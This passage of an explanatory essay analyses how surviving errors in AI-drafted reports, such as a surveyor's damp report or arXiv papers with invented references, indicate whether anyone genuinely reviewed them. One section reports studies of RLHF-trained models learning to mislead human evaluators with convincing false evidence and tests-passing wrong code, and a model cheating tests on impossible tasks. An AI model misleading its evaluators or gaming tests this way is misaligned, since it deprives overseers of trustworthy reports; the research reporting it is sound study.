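The base rate of skipped reviews also varies with the reviewer's workload. *Flow-by-Flow* describes reviewers with too much to read who approve submissions in batches with little or no examination, or who go by the applicant's reputation instead of the content. If the firm's log shows that the surveyor signed forty reports in ten minutes, the relevant base rate is the one for reports signed in such batches, which must be very high. Her average over the year, or the firm's, would be misleading.

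Past disciplinary cases are a bad source of base rates. Gill found that research on killer nurses drew on convictions that courts later overturned, including that of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse. Lists of warning signs based on this research included features that prosecutors had used against her. A firm that uses the number of reviewers it has disciplined to estimate how many don't review properly would likewise count those it disciplined wrongly, and would also miss those it never caught.

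A better method is to pick a random sample of reports before anyone complains and use browser logs or working notes to find out whether the signers did the required checks.

### When the surveyor checked part of the report

So far the calculation has compared a genuine review with no checking, but many reviews fall in between. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) suggests labelling texts on a scale that separates no review, automated review only, partial human review, full human review, and independent or multi-stage validation.

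Suppose four of the nine errors are on the first five pages, the other five come later, and the misses are again independent, which keeps the arithmetic simple. If the surveyor read nothing, all nine errors survive. If she read only the first five pages, all nine survive with probability 0.713⁴, or 26%. If she read the whole report, the probability is 4.8%. The survival of all nine errors is therefore about 4 times as likely if she read nothing as if she read only the first five pages, and about 5 times as likely if she read only those pages as if she read the whole report.

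Now suppose that, at her firm, 10% of signers read nothing, 30% read only the first five pages and 60% read everything. Given that all nine errors survived, those probabilities become 48%, 38% and 14%. The landlord can therefore be 86% sure that she skipped at least some of her checks, but only 48% sure that she skipped all of them, which is what he has accused her of. Allowing for the correlation would weaken both conclusions.

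People who check only when something looks wrong are harder to classify. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11% said they checked if a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. A surveyor who works this way would catch a repair estimate of £4 million for a damp wall, but not a believable citation to a paper that doesn't exist. Ten more believable errors on the landlord's list would therefore be little evidence that the surveyor hadn't read the report.

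### Why a clean report proves little

A report without errors counts less in the surveyor's favour than surviving errors count against her, because the draft may not have had any errors to begin with.

Suppose that 60% of the AI's drafts have no serious errors and the other 40% have one each. If nobody checks the drafts, 60% of the signed reports are clean. If surveyors genuinely review them and catch 28.7% of the errors, about 71% are clean. A clean report is therefore nearly as common without a review as with one. If 10% of reviews are nominal, finding no errors in a report lowers the probability that its review was nominal only to about 8.5%.

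Better AI makes a clean report even less informative. If 95% of drafts have no serious errors, a clean report lowers the probability that nobody reviewed the draft only from 10% to 9.9%. A firm that judges its reviewers by the quality of what they sign would learn almost nothing about them, and a reviewer who stopped checking could go unnoticed for years.

A clean report is better evidence of review if the firm has the draft and knows it contained errors, but someone must then determine whether the surveyor or a program removed them. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* warns that "a polished text is not necessarily a reviewed text".

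A report with no errors can be evidence against human review. If the AI's draft had nine serious errors and the signed report has none, a genuine reviewer had about a 1 in 550 chance of finding them all, according to the model fitted to the *BMJ* data. Surveyors may be much better at finding errors in damp reports than *BMJ* reviewers were at finding flaws in clinical trials, and they have more reason to keep looking after the first few. But if the surveyor also ran the draft through a second AI model that removes all nine errors even one time in twenty, that model is the more likely explanation for the clean report.

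## What careful reviewers miss

The *BMJ* reviewers were checking clinical trials, so their detection rate is only a rough guide to that of a surveyor checking a damp report. Researchers have also given radiologists, doctors and programmers work with known errors in it. Most of them seem to have looked at the work, but they still missed many of the errors.

### Nine errors in each of three papers

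In the *BMJ* trial that supplied the 28.7% figure, Schroter and colleagues randomly split 607 of the journal's reviewers into three groups. One attended a workshop, one worked through a self-taught package, and one had no training. Everyone received the same three reports of clinical trials, some months apart. The researchers had added nine major and five minor errors of method to each report. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first report, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They did worse on the minor errors, finding an average of 0.85 to 1.09 out of five, or 17% to 22%, according to Houghton.

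Training helped only briefly. In their earlier report on the trial, Schroter and colleagues found that the two trained groups caught on average 3.14 and 2.96 major errors after training, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months later the difference had disappeared. A firm that has sent its surveyors on a short course can't assume that they now catch most errors.

Reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial allocates patients to treatments. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to catch errors about a study's context. Catching such errors probably takes knowledge of other work in the field as well as careful reading.

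These reviewers did examine the papers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that they spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper with training and about 109 without. But these averages could include a few people who barely read the paper, so the trial's miss rate is an upper bound for careful reviewers with the same background.

The correction is small for a single error. If 20% of the reviewers did no real checking and found nothing, the other 80% must have found an average of 3.2 of the nine errors in the first paper, or 36%. The likelihood ratio for one surviving error would rise from 1.4 to 1.6.

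Expertise may matter more. Houghton points out that some reviewers may not have known the methods of randomised trials well and might have done better on other kinds of paper. A surveyor checking a report on damp is at least working in her own field. Still, the *BMJ* result is not isolated. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a finding that peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

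How easily a reviewer sees an error can also depend on what surrounds it. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals received one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave the identical methods higher marks in the positive one. A surveyor who left the flats suspecting rising damp might likewise read a draft less critically if it gives rising damp as the cause than if it gives a leaking pipe.

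### Overseeing an AI agent

People can miss errors in an agent's work even when they look busy and feel confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw AI agents on tasks that sometimes contained a silent defect, a mistake that causes no visible failure. Participants who missed one often reported high confidence, and seeing the previous round's outcome didn't correct their confidence. If the surveyor insists that she checked the report thoroughly, she may be sincere, and she may even have checked it as she describes.

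Participants were more vigilant right after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. With only eleven cases, the true rate there could be as high as about 40%, and the study calls the evidence suggestive. If the two figures are roughly right, a surviving defect favors "no review" by a ratio of 2 right after a visible failure and 1.1 after an intervening correct task, for the same kind of reviewer doing the same job.

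Participants who found a defect tended to take longer and to pause more without typing. Dealing with a defect takes time in itself, so a quick review isn't necessarily careless. Physiological measurements varied so much from person to person that they were of little use as a general sign of oversight.

Having a second AI model help with the checking may not help reviewers catch more of the serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. They found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention elsewhere. A surveyor who worked conscientiously through a second model's comments could therefore produce a report with its trivial errors corrected and its serious ones intact, which would look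 as if someone had only skimmed it.

### Wrong advice about an X-ray

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and some of the clearest measurements now come from medical imaging. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) borrows an explanation that can apply even when reviewers don't skip the check, from research on people who check the coding of survey answers. Checkers try to save mental effort, so they may accept a suggestion without working through the case. They rely on shortcuts such as first impressions, and they defer to a source that they like or that seems competent. They also expect a system to follow some logic, so they look for a reason why an odd suggestion might be right.

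*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

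These percentages are not quite detection rates, because a radiologist who rejected the AI's category but chose another wrong one still counted as wrong. The advice was also simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists responded to advice they believed came from an AI rather than how they work with a real product.

This result affects how to interpret the six wrong grades that the surveyor shared with the AI. The earlier figure of 1 in 64 assumed that a careful reviewer accepts each wrong grade half the time. If she accepted wrong grades as often as the very experienced radiologists did, and all their wrong ratings matched the AI's, the chance of her accepting all six would be about 1 in 38. At the rate for inexperienced radiologists, it would be about 1 in 4, and the six shared mistakes would be poor evidence that she never opened the photographs.

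Warning people doesn't remove the bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' results overall but misled them on hard cases.

The effect isn't always so large. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted an X-ray, saw the AI's feedback, and could then change their answers. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. Making a decision first may have protected them, though the participants and images also differed from those in the mammogram experiment. The surveyor's firm might have reduced the AI's influence by asking her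 to grade the photographs before she saw the AI's grades, and it would have had a record that she looked at them.

### Drafts that read well

The surveyor's main job was to check prose, and the closest comparison is the simulation in which 20 doctors handled AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the four faulty drafts:

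- a typo in the name of a medicine
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by most of the doctors, whether it was visible on the page, like the typo, or took clinical reasoning to catch, like the last two. Only five doctors dealt with the ketoacidosis, which gives a surviving error of that kind a ratio of 1.3. PcMED Project notes that just one doctor caught all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts.

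A dangerous error isn't necessarily good evidence that nobody reviewed the output, even though the landlord is likely to be angriest about the error that could have done the most harm.

Omissions are especially hard to catch because, as *For the record* points out, a reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who worked from the draft with the invented treatment, five removed it and the least experienced left it in. One error and six doctors make a very small sample, but a catch rate of five in six would give a ratio of 6.

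The researchers checked the six omissions against notes the same doctors had written by hand. In 21 of 36 cases (58%), the doctor had left out the same item, which the researchers took to mean that the missing details were not very important. If doctors are as likely to leave an item out when reviewing a draft as when writing from scratch, its absence is at most 1.7 times as likely without review as with it. Likewise, the landlord should find out whether surveyors normally mention gutters before he complains that the report leaves them out.

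Good prose may make reviewers less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but reports finding no study that tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment on models that learned to win approval, described below.

### Rare errors, extra work and short deadlines

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it among people who labelled images in batches. They missed a smaller share of targets in batches where more of the images contained one.

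In one of the studies, when the target was rarest, appearing in 10% of images, combining up to seven judgements per image made misses more common. This happens whenever the typical person is more likely to miss a target than to see it. If each person independently misses it 60% of the time, a majority of three will miss it 65% of the time, and a majority of seven 71%. A review in which any one person can flag a problem works differently, because only one reviewer has to notice it.

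As AI models improve, reviewers will see fewer errors and will probably catch a smaller share of them. The prevalence effect suggests that one serious error is easier to miss in an otherwise excellent report, although a landlord might argue that it must have stood out. The researchers who tested the 20 doctors offered a similar explanation for their result, that a run of sound drafts had dulled the doctors' vigilance, but they had no comparison group that saw more faulty drafts.

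People also rely more on a tool they have rarely seen fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. These differences are modest, and the experiment measured how willing people were to rely on the tool, not whether they would notice its mistakes.

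Extra work can also lead reviewers to accept errors. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check carbon-dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct any figure they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. Some may have noticed errors and let them pass, while others may have stopped looking for them. A surveyor who notices a wrong repair cost but leaves it in because correcting it means calling a builder has still checked the figure, though this is arguably worse than missing the error.

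Paying participants for accuracy had no consistent effect in the same experiment. Beck and colleagues had measured participants' attitudes to AI a week earlier, and these attitudes predicted performance better than anything else, with sceptics catching more errors. So a surveyor who likes the technology may miss errors that a sceptical colleague would find, even if both try equally hard.

Time pressure probably makes all of this worse. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide. Even so, the *BMJ* reviewers spent nearly two hours on each paper and still missed most of the major errors.

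### Does training on approval hide the errors?

By one argument, surviving errors are almost worthless as evidence of whether a human reviewed the output. The people whose ratings help train a model mark responses down only for the errors they notice, so training removes the noticeable errors and leaves the others. Human reviewers have much the same blind spots as the raters. The errors that reach a signed report would then be ones that genuine reviewers also miss.

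In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect the mistakes of AI agents that do safety research to be "concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch". They also expect mistakes unlike those people make, which reviewers may overlook even when the fix is easy. Their example is an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away to the model. Such a mistake looks glaring once someone has pointed it out, and a landlord listing errors afterwards would probably call it obvious.

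Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the idea on people. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on ratings.) In one part, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In another, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

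Human evaluators approved the models' work more often after the models were trained, although the work was barely more accurate. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it with one training method, and 46.7% and 70.2% with another. Approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. On the two-answer questions, evaluators rejected fewer of the trained models' wrong answers than they would have by guessing at random.

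The reviewers put in at least as much effort after training as before. On the questions, they used the full three minutes both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that people checking programs typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. Its code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests. The models trained to answer questions learned to defend wrong answers consistently, whereas the untrained ones had sometimes argued for one answer and then chosen the other. The trained models also invented more convincing evidence.

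This is good evidence that the effect exists, but the effect only weakened the evidence from surviving errors. The detection rate for wrong programs fell from about 70% to 52%, which lowers the ratio from 3.4 to 2.1. For wrong answers, the ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.5 with the first method and from 2.1 to 1.4 with the second. The models were small and are now old, and a more capable model's errors might be harder to detect.

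The effect also depends on what training rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct rather than for looking correct, the models misled people far less often. Developers can reward correctness where a computer can check the answer, as with much code and arithmetic. The argument is therefore stronger for the surveyor's diagnosis of damp, on which experts may disagree, than for the total of the repair costs.

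Raters and later reviewers don't always miss the same errors. A rater who sees a draft damp report has no site notes, so she can't catch a wrong visit date, and training on her ratings doesn't remove such errors. A later reviewer may still catch them easily if she carries out the checks her job requires.

Models also still make plenty of errors that people can see. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many are currently "relatively easy to catch". They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Most of the doctors caught the invented splint, and lawyers have filed invented cases that a single search would have exposed.

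Reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in the *BMJ* papers. People made those errors, not a model trained to please anyone, so we don't need the argument to explain why reviewers miss so much.

The argument is more convincing about the typical surviving error than about every surviving error. Suppose a model would make 50 plain errors, which genuine reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Training on ratings then removes 45 of the plain ones. Without review, 5 plain and 50 subtle errors survive. After genuine review, an average of half a plain error and about 45 subtle ones survive. Each subtle error is only about 1.1 times as likely to survive without review as with it, so a long list of them proves little even before allowing for correlation. But a plain error is still 10 times as likely to survive without review, so it is as informative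 as it was before training, though rarer.

Wen and colleagues' results complicate this, because training also made wrong answers to the same questions more convincing. An error that looks obvious may be harder to catch when a newer model wrote the text around it, so detection rates need to be measured again as models change.

### Detection rates and likelihood ratios

The table converts the rates into likelihood ratios for a single surviving error, assuming every error survives if nobody checks. The measured rates come from experiments whose participants knew they were taking part in research or reviewing for a journal, and none of the participants was a surveyor. The assumed rates are only illustrations until someone tests other surveyors on the same draft.

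| Error and reviewer | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major error of method, *BMJ* reviewers | 29–33% | 1.4–1.5 | Measured |
| Minor error of method, *BMJ* reviewers | 17–22% | 1.2–1.3 | Measured |
| Biased randomisation, *BMJ* reviewers who rejected the paper | over 60% | over 2.5 | Measured |
| Biased randomisation, *BMJ* reviewers who did not reject it | under 40% | under 1.7 | Measured |
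| Silent defect in an agent's work, just after a visible failure | 50% | 2 | Measured, 24 cases |
| Silent defect in an agent's work, one correct task later | 9% | 1.1 | Measured, 11 cases |
| Wrong program, before training for approval | 70% | 3.4 | Measured |
| Wrong program, after training for approval | 52% | 2.1 | Measured |
| Wrong answer about a long passage, before training for approval | 53–59% | 2.1–2.4 | Measured |
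| Wrong answer about a long passage, after training for approval | 30–35% | 1.4–1.5 | Measured |
| Wrong AI rating of a mammogram, inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 1.2 | Measured as correct ratings, so a minimum |
| Wrong AI rating of a mammogram, very experienced radiologists | 46% | 1.8 | Measured as correct ratings, so a minimum |
| Faulty AI reply to a patient, average of four errors | 33% | 1.5 | Measured |
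| Invented treatment in a discharge note | 83% | 6 | Measured, one error and six doctors |
| Significant error in a speech-recognition note | about 88% | about 8 | Inferred from error rates before and after review |
| Wrong total that the surveyor had no duty to check | 5% | 1.1 | Assumed |
| Condensation mistaken for rising damp | 30% | 1.4 | Assumed |
| Wrong visit date, compared with site notes | 80% | 5 | Assumed |
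| Non-existent paper, when the surveyor opens every reference | 98% | 50 | Assumed |

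## Fabricated references and leftover chatbot text

If the surveyor had to open every reference, an invented one has a ratio of about 50, far higher than any measured one, because anyone who tries to open it will almost certainly notice the problem. Trying takes only a minute or two, so she has little excuse for skipping it, and an invented paper is unlikely to have been added after she checked the report.

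We can compare other errors in the same way. Suppose she signs another AI-drafted report with five errors. For each error, the table gives one ratio if she only had to read the report through, and another if she also had to open every source and find the relevant passage. The ratio for faulty reasoning uses the *BMJ* detection rate, and the others are assumptions.

| Error in the signed report | Ratio if she only had to read it | Ratio if she also had to check the sources |
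|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's remark, such as an offer to shorten the summary | 100 | 100 |
| Moisture readings with a note saying to replace them with real ones | 50 | 50 |
| A reference to a paper that does not exist | 1.1 | 50 |
| A real paper cited for something it does not say | 1.1 | 3 |
| A subtle flaw in the reasoning about the cause of the damp | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Anyone who reads the page should notice the remark and the note, even if they know nothing about damp. Without the note, the invented readings would look real, and she could catch them only by comparing them with her site notes. Checking what a real paper says takes longer than checking that it exists, and two careful people may disagree about whether it supports a claim. The flawed reasoning may have survived because she found it convincing.

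### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv is a website where researchers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers before peer review. In May 2026 it announced that it would suspend authors for leaving in conspicuous errors of this kind. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, set out the penalty in a thread on X, which FlowingData (2026) reprints. It applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors failed to check what a language model had written for them. In that case, he wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

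His examples, which 404 Media quotes, are made-up references and remarks that the model left in the text. One remark is an offer to change a 200-word summary, and another is an instruction to replace illustrative data with real numbers from the experiment. According to the thread, authors are also responsible for plagiarism, bias and ordinary mistakes in AI-written text, but the ban as worded requires proof that they didn't check the text.

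Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that Dietterich announced this on X, not on a formal arXiv page. The policy is based on an older arXiv rule that each author is individually responsible for everything in a paper, however it was produced. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, discussed the policy with CERN Courier (2026), which describes it as enforcement of existing standards.

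arXiv looks for suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can complain about papers that it missed. A moderator flags the problem and the section chair has to confirm it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. heise online adds that authors get no warning before a ban. They can appeal.

The ban lasts a year. After that, Dietterich wrote, arXiv will take an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. He gave no end date, and Economist Writing Every Day raises the objection that this amounts to a lifetime ban on preprints. Sigurðsson describes a milder policy, under which suspended authors can ask for reinstatement and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work from only some of them, depending on the reason for the suspension. That requirement typically ends after three such papers.

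### From one unchecked item to the whole paper

Dietterich defended the policy to Nature by asking what else authors are "not checking for" if they don't check simple things. The answer depends on which simple thing they didn't check.

Suppose that 60% of authors who start from an AI draft check everything, 30% check the text and results but never open the references, and 10% check nothing. Authors who check everything leave in a made-up reference 2% of the time, and the others always leave it in. If we find one in a paper, there is a 97% chance the authors didn't check the references, but only a 24% chance they checked nothing. Finding it doesn't change the three-to-one ratio of authors who skip only the references to authors who check nothing.

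Suppose we find a chatbot's remark instead. Authors who check everything leave in such a remark 1% of the time, and those who read the text but not the references do so 5% of the time. The chance that the authors checked nothing is then 83%. In its headline, The Next Web described the policy as a ban for papers that researchers "did not bother to read". It is reasonable to conclude from a leftover remark that researchers didn't read their paper, but not from an invented reference.

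The best data on real papers come from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 111 million references. Invented references usually appear in small numbers among real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by only 0.1. We would expect this if many authors did real research and took a few references from a chatbot without opening them. But the audit didn't test the papers' findings, so the research may have been careless too.

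One result supports Dietterich. By August 2025, invented references were 4.5 times as common in papers that arXiv's moderators rejected as in papers they accepted, so invented references seem to accompany other problems. Some of that gap may come from the screening itself, because arXiv's automated tools look for unusual bibliographies.

arXiv also doesn't need to prove that authors checked nothing. It relies on their checks because it has no peer review of its own, and one clear lapse may be reason enough to stop relying on them. But a university that treated the ban as proof that a researcher never read her own paper would be making the landlord's mistake.

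### Should every co-author pay?

arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible. That is defensible as a condition of signing, but it says little about what each person did. In a team of five, one author may handle the references while another runs the statistics. An invented reference suggests that none of the five opened it, yet the statistician may have done every check her colleagues expected of her. On arXiv's definition of an author's role, her review was still nominal for the references.

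Joint responsibility applies only to people who agreed to be authors. Sigurðsson says that adding someone without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the person's institution. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv lets the collaboration identify and punish that person, though arXiv may also suspend them. This is sensible, but a team of five can usually also work out who added a reference.

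Zhao and colleagues found that papers by larger teams had lower rates of invented references. Extra authors may catch some of the inventions, or larger teams may rely less on chatbots for their references.

### Supporters and critics

Anna Abalkina, a research-integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, welcomes the ban as a measure mainly against paper mills, companies that sell authorship of papers. The physics blog 4gravitons (2026) also supports it. Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher interviewed in Grove (2026), *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, calls a year's ban lenient. He argues that someone who cites an invented work hasn't read what they cite.

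Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, told Grove that an invented reference is like driving 3 mph over the speed limit. He says errors creep in as economics papers pass between many co-authors, and he thinks citing a real paper for something it doesn't say is much worse. He is probably right about the harm, but arXiv is using the error as evidence that authors skipped a check, and a miscited paper is much weaker evidence of that. Futurism's *Check Your Work* (2026) describes a "vocal minority" of academics who want to write papers with AI without being responsible for fabrications in its output, which is harder to defend when checking that a reference exists takes so little effort.

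Natalie Khalil, who runs an AI peer-review company, objects that banned researchers will just publish elsewhere. Dietterich replies that this doesn't oblige arXiv to host their papers.

Enforcement looks like the more serious problem. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson of Northwestern University notes that thousands of arXiv papers a year probably contain invented references, and that staff would have to judge every case and answer the appeals. He adds that the ban will deter hardly anyone if arXiv pursues only a few cases. It could also be unfair, since an author with hostile readers would be more likely to face a complaint than an equally careless colleague. The workload has since grown. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received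 42,000 new papers in October 2026, and Gault (2026) reports that arXiv is limiting how often authors can submit because its moderators are struggling to keep up.

### How common invented references are

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections of papers in 2025. By August, invented references accounted for 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 1.91% on SSRN (mostly social science and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central (published biomedical papers).

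Tay summarises an audit in *The Lancet* that searched about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *GhostCite* found invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07% of papers from leading AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025.

The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabricated references in PubMed Central in total, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for August 2025 alone. The audit tested only references with a PubMed identification number, which many invented references probably lack, so its figures are best read as a minimum.

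Most invented references also get past journals. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. An invented reference in a published paper is therefore only weak evidence that the journal's referees didn't review it, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Few journals expect referees to open every reference. The estimate leaves out papers that journals rejected, so referees may have caught more invented references than it suggests.

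### Real references that look invented

A reference that a computer can't find may still be real. When Zhao and colleagues first looked up titles in two large databases, they found 95.1%. A firm that stopped there would flag nearly one reference in twenty. If the missing references were spread at random, a paper with thirty references would have a 78% chance of at least one flag.

Many of these flags were for non-academic sources or for titles that software had extracted wrongly. Even after the researchers had dealt with those and searched Google Scholar, they couldn't trace some references in papers from before ChatGPT, which ChatGPT can't have invented. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues mention papers in non-English journals, which authors may cite by a translated title. The researchers therefore estimate only how far the untraceable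 share has risen since late 2022. This works for a whole literature, but it can't show that a particular reference is fake.

Tay ran a smaller test on 100 references from two AI research tools. An automatic checker flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real. Some lacked a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign. Others had the wrong first author or the title of a different version, and one gave "Cite Unseen" as "Unseen".

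Some references are harder to classify. Nature (2026) describes one that credited Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist known for exposing fake papers. Its title resembled that of a preprint he posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. He suspected an AI, and he may well be right, but someone could have read his preprint and then asked a chatbot to format the reference. Before accusing anyone, an investigator should find the real work that most resembles the reference and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

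Other clues can help investigators decide which references to look up. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that fabricated references list fewer authors than real ones, 1.81 on average. Given one fabricated and one real reference, software using only bibliographic details picked out the fabricated one about 88% of the time. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that invented researchers often have names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Real people have those names too, so neither clue proves that a reference is fabricated.

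### Innocent routes

The more conspicuous an error is, the more an accuser has to consider how it could have reached the final version despite a review. Suppose genuine reviewers miss a chatbot's remark 1% of the time, which gives the ratio of 100 in the table. If the surveyor's office also sends out the wrong version of 2% of its reports, the remark will reach the landlord after about 3% of genuine reviews, and the ratio falls to about 34. Even if reviewers never missed the remark, the ratio couldn't exceed 50.

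If the office did send the wrong file, the surveyor should have a corrected copy saved before the report went out. A copy on a system where she can't change the dates would be the most convincing.

Someone may also have added the error after she signed. An office assistant might ask a chatbot to tidy the summary and paste in its whole reply, including the offer to shorten it. Because one careless paste can add a remark like this, the explanation is more plausible here than it would be for a flaw in the reasoning. The document's edit history or a locked copy of the signed version would show whether the sentence was there when she signed.

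She might instead have copied an invented reference from someone else's paper, as scientists copy citation misprints. Finding the same reference in an earlier paper, along with evidence that she had that paper while writing, would support this. If so, she didn't take the reference from a chatbot, but she still cited it without looking it up. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers from *GhostCite* in which 41.5% said they pasted in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

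Her defence would be stronger if she had looked the reference up. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works they could trace only to other papers' reference lists. A surveyor who searched for the title might find such an entry and take it as confirmation. Her search history and a dated copy of the entry would show that she had done some checking, although she hadn't opened the paper.

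A co-author can also change a paper at the last minute. Version history with named accounts would show who made the change, and messages would show whether the others then approved the final text. If they did, the late edit is a much weaker excuse. Sigurðsson says that collaboration members have posted papers on arXiv without internal clearance. In such cases, the submission record should identify the account that posted the paper.

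Miller, who recently had a stroke, told Grove that he can imagine pressing "delete" on a bad citation without the keyboard registering it. An earlier comment marking that citation for removal would make this explanation much more believable.

### Why conspicuous errors should become rarer

Most invented references come from asking a general-purpose chatbot for sources without giving it a way to look them up. In experiments between 2023 and 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, chatbots made up 19.9% to 91.4% of the references they gave. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses when nobody had asked for them.

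AI research tools search a database before writing an answer. In a typical design described by Tay, the software retrieves records of papers and gives each a label, such as R1. The model writes an answer using those labels, and ordinary code checks each label against the list of retrieved papers. If a label isn't on the list, the model has to try again. Otherwise the code fills in the full references, so the model can't make one up. Fake records in the database could still end up in the references.

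Authors can also run their reference lists through automatic checkers, many of which are free. Wiley's publishing platform already screens submissions for referencing errors. An author could delete whatever a checker flags without reading the remaining sources, so a clean reference list would be poor evidence that she had opened them.

The published figures don't show a decline yet. The *Lancet* rate was still rising in early 2026, and Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off in 2025. They suggest AI search tools and research assistants may have contributed to the rise from mid-2024, because these tools gather citations automatically. Tay's results, however, suggest dedicated academic tools are not the main source. Miller expects invented references to disappear within a few years or even months. That is plausible for people who use tools with reliable checks, but less so for people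 who keep pasting references from general chatbots.

A tool that retrieves sources can still copy a wrong date from its database, cite R1 for an idea it found in R2, or cite the right paper but overstate its findings. Zhao and colleagues say that citing real works for claims they don't contain is more common than citing invented ones and harder to detect. If each such error has the assumed ratio of 3, two in the surveyor's report would have a combined ratio of at most 9, even if they were independent, compared with 50 for a single invented paper.

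## Planting errors to test reviewers

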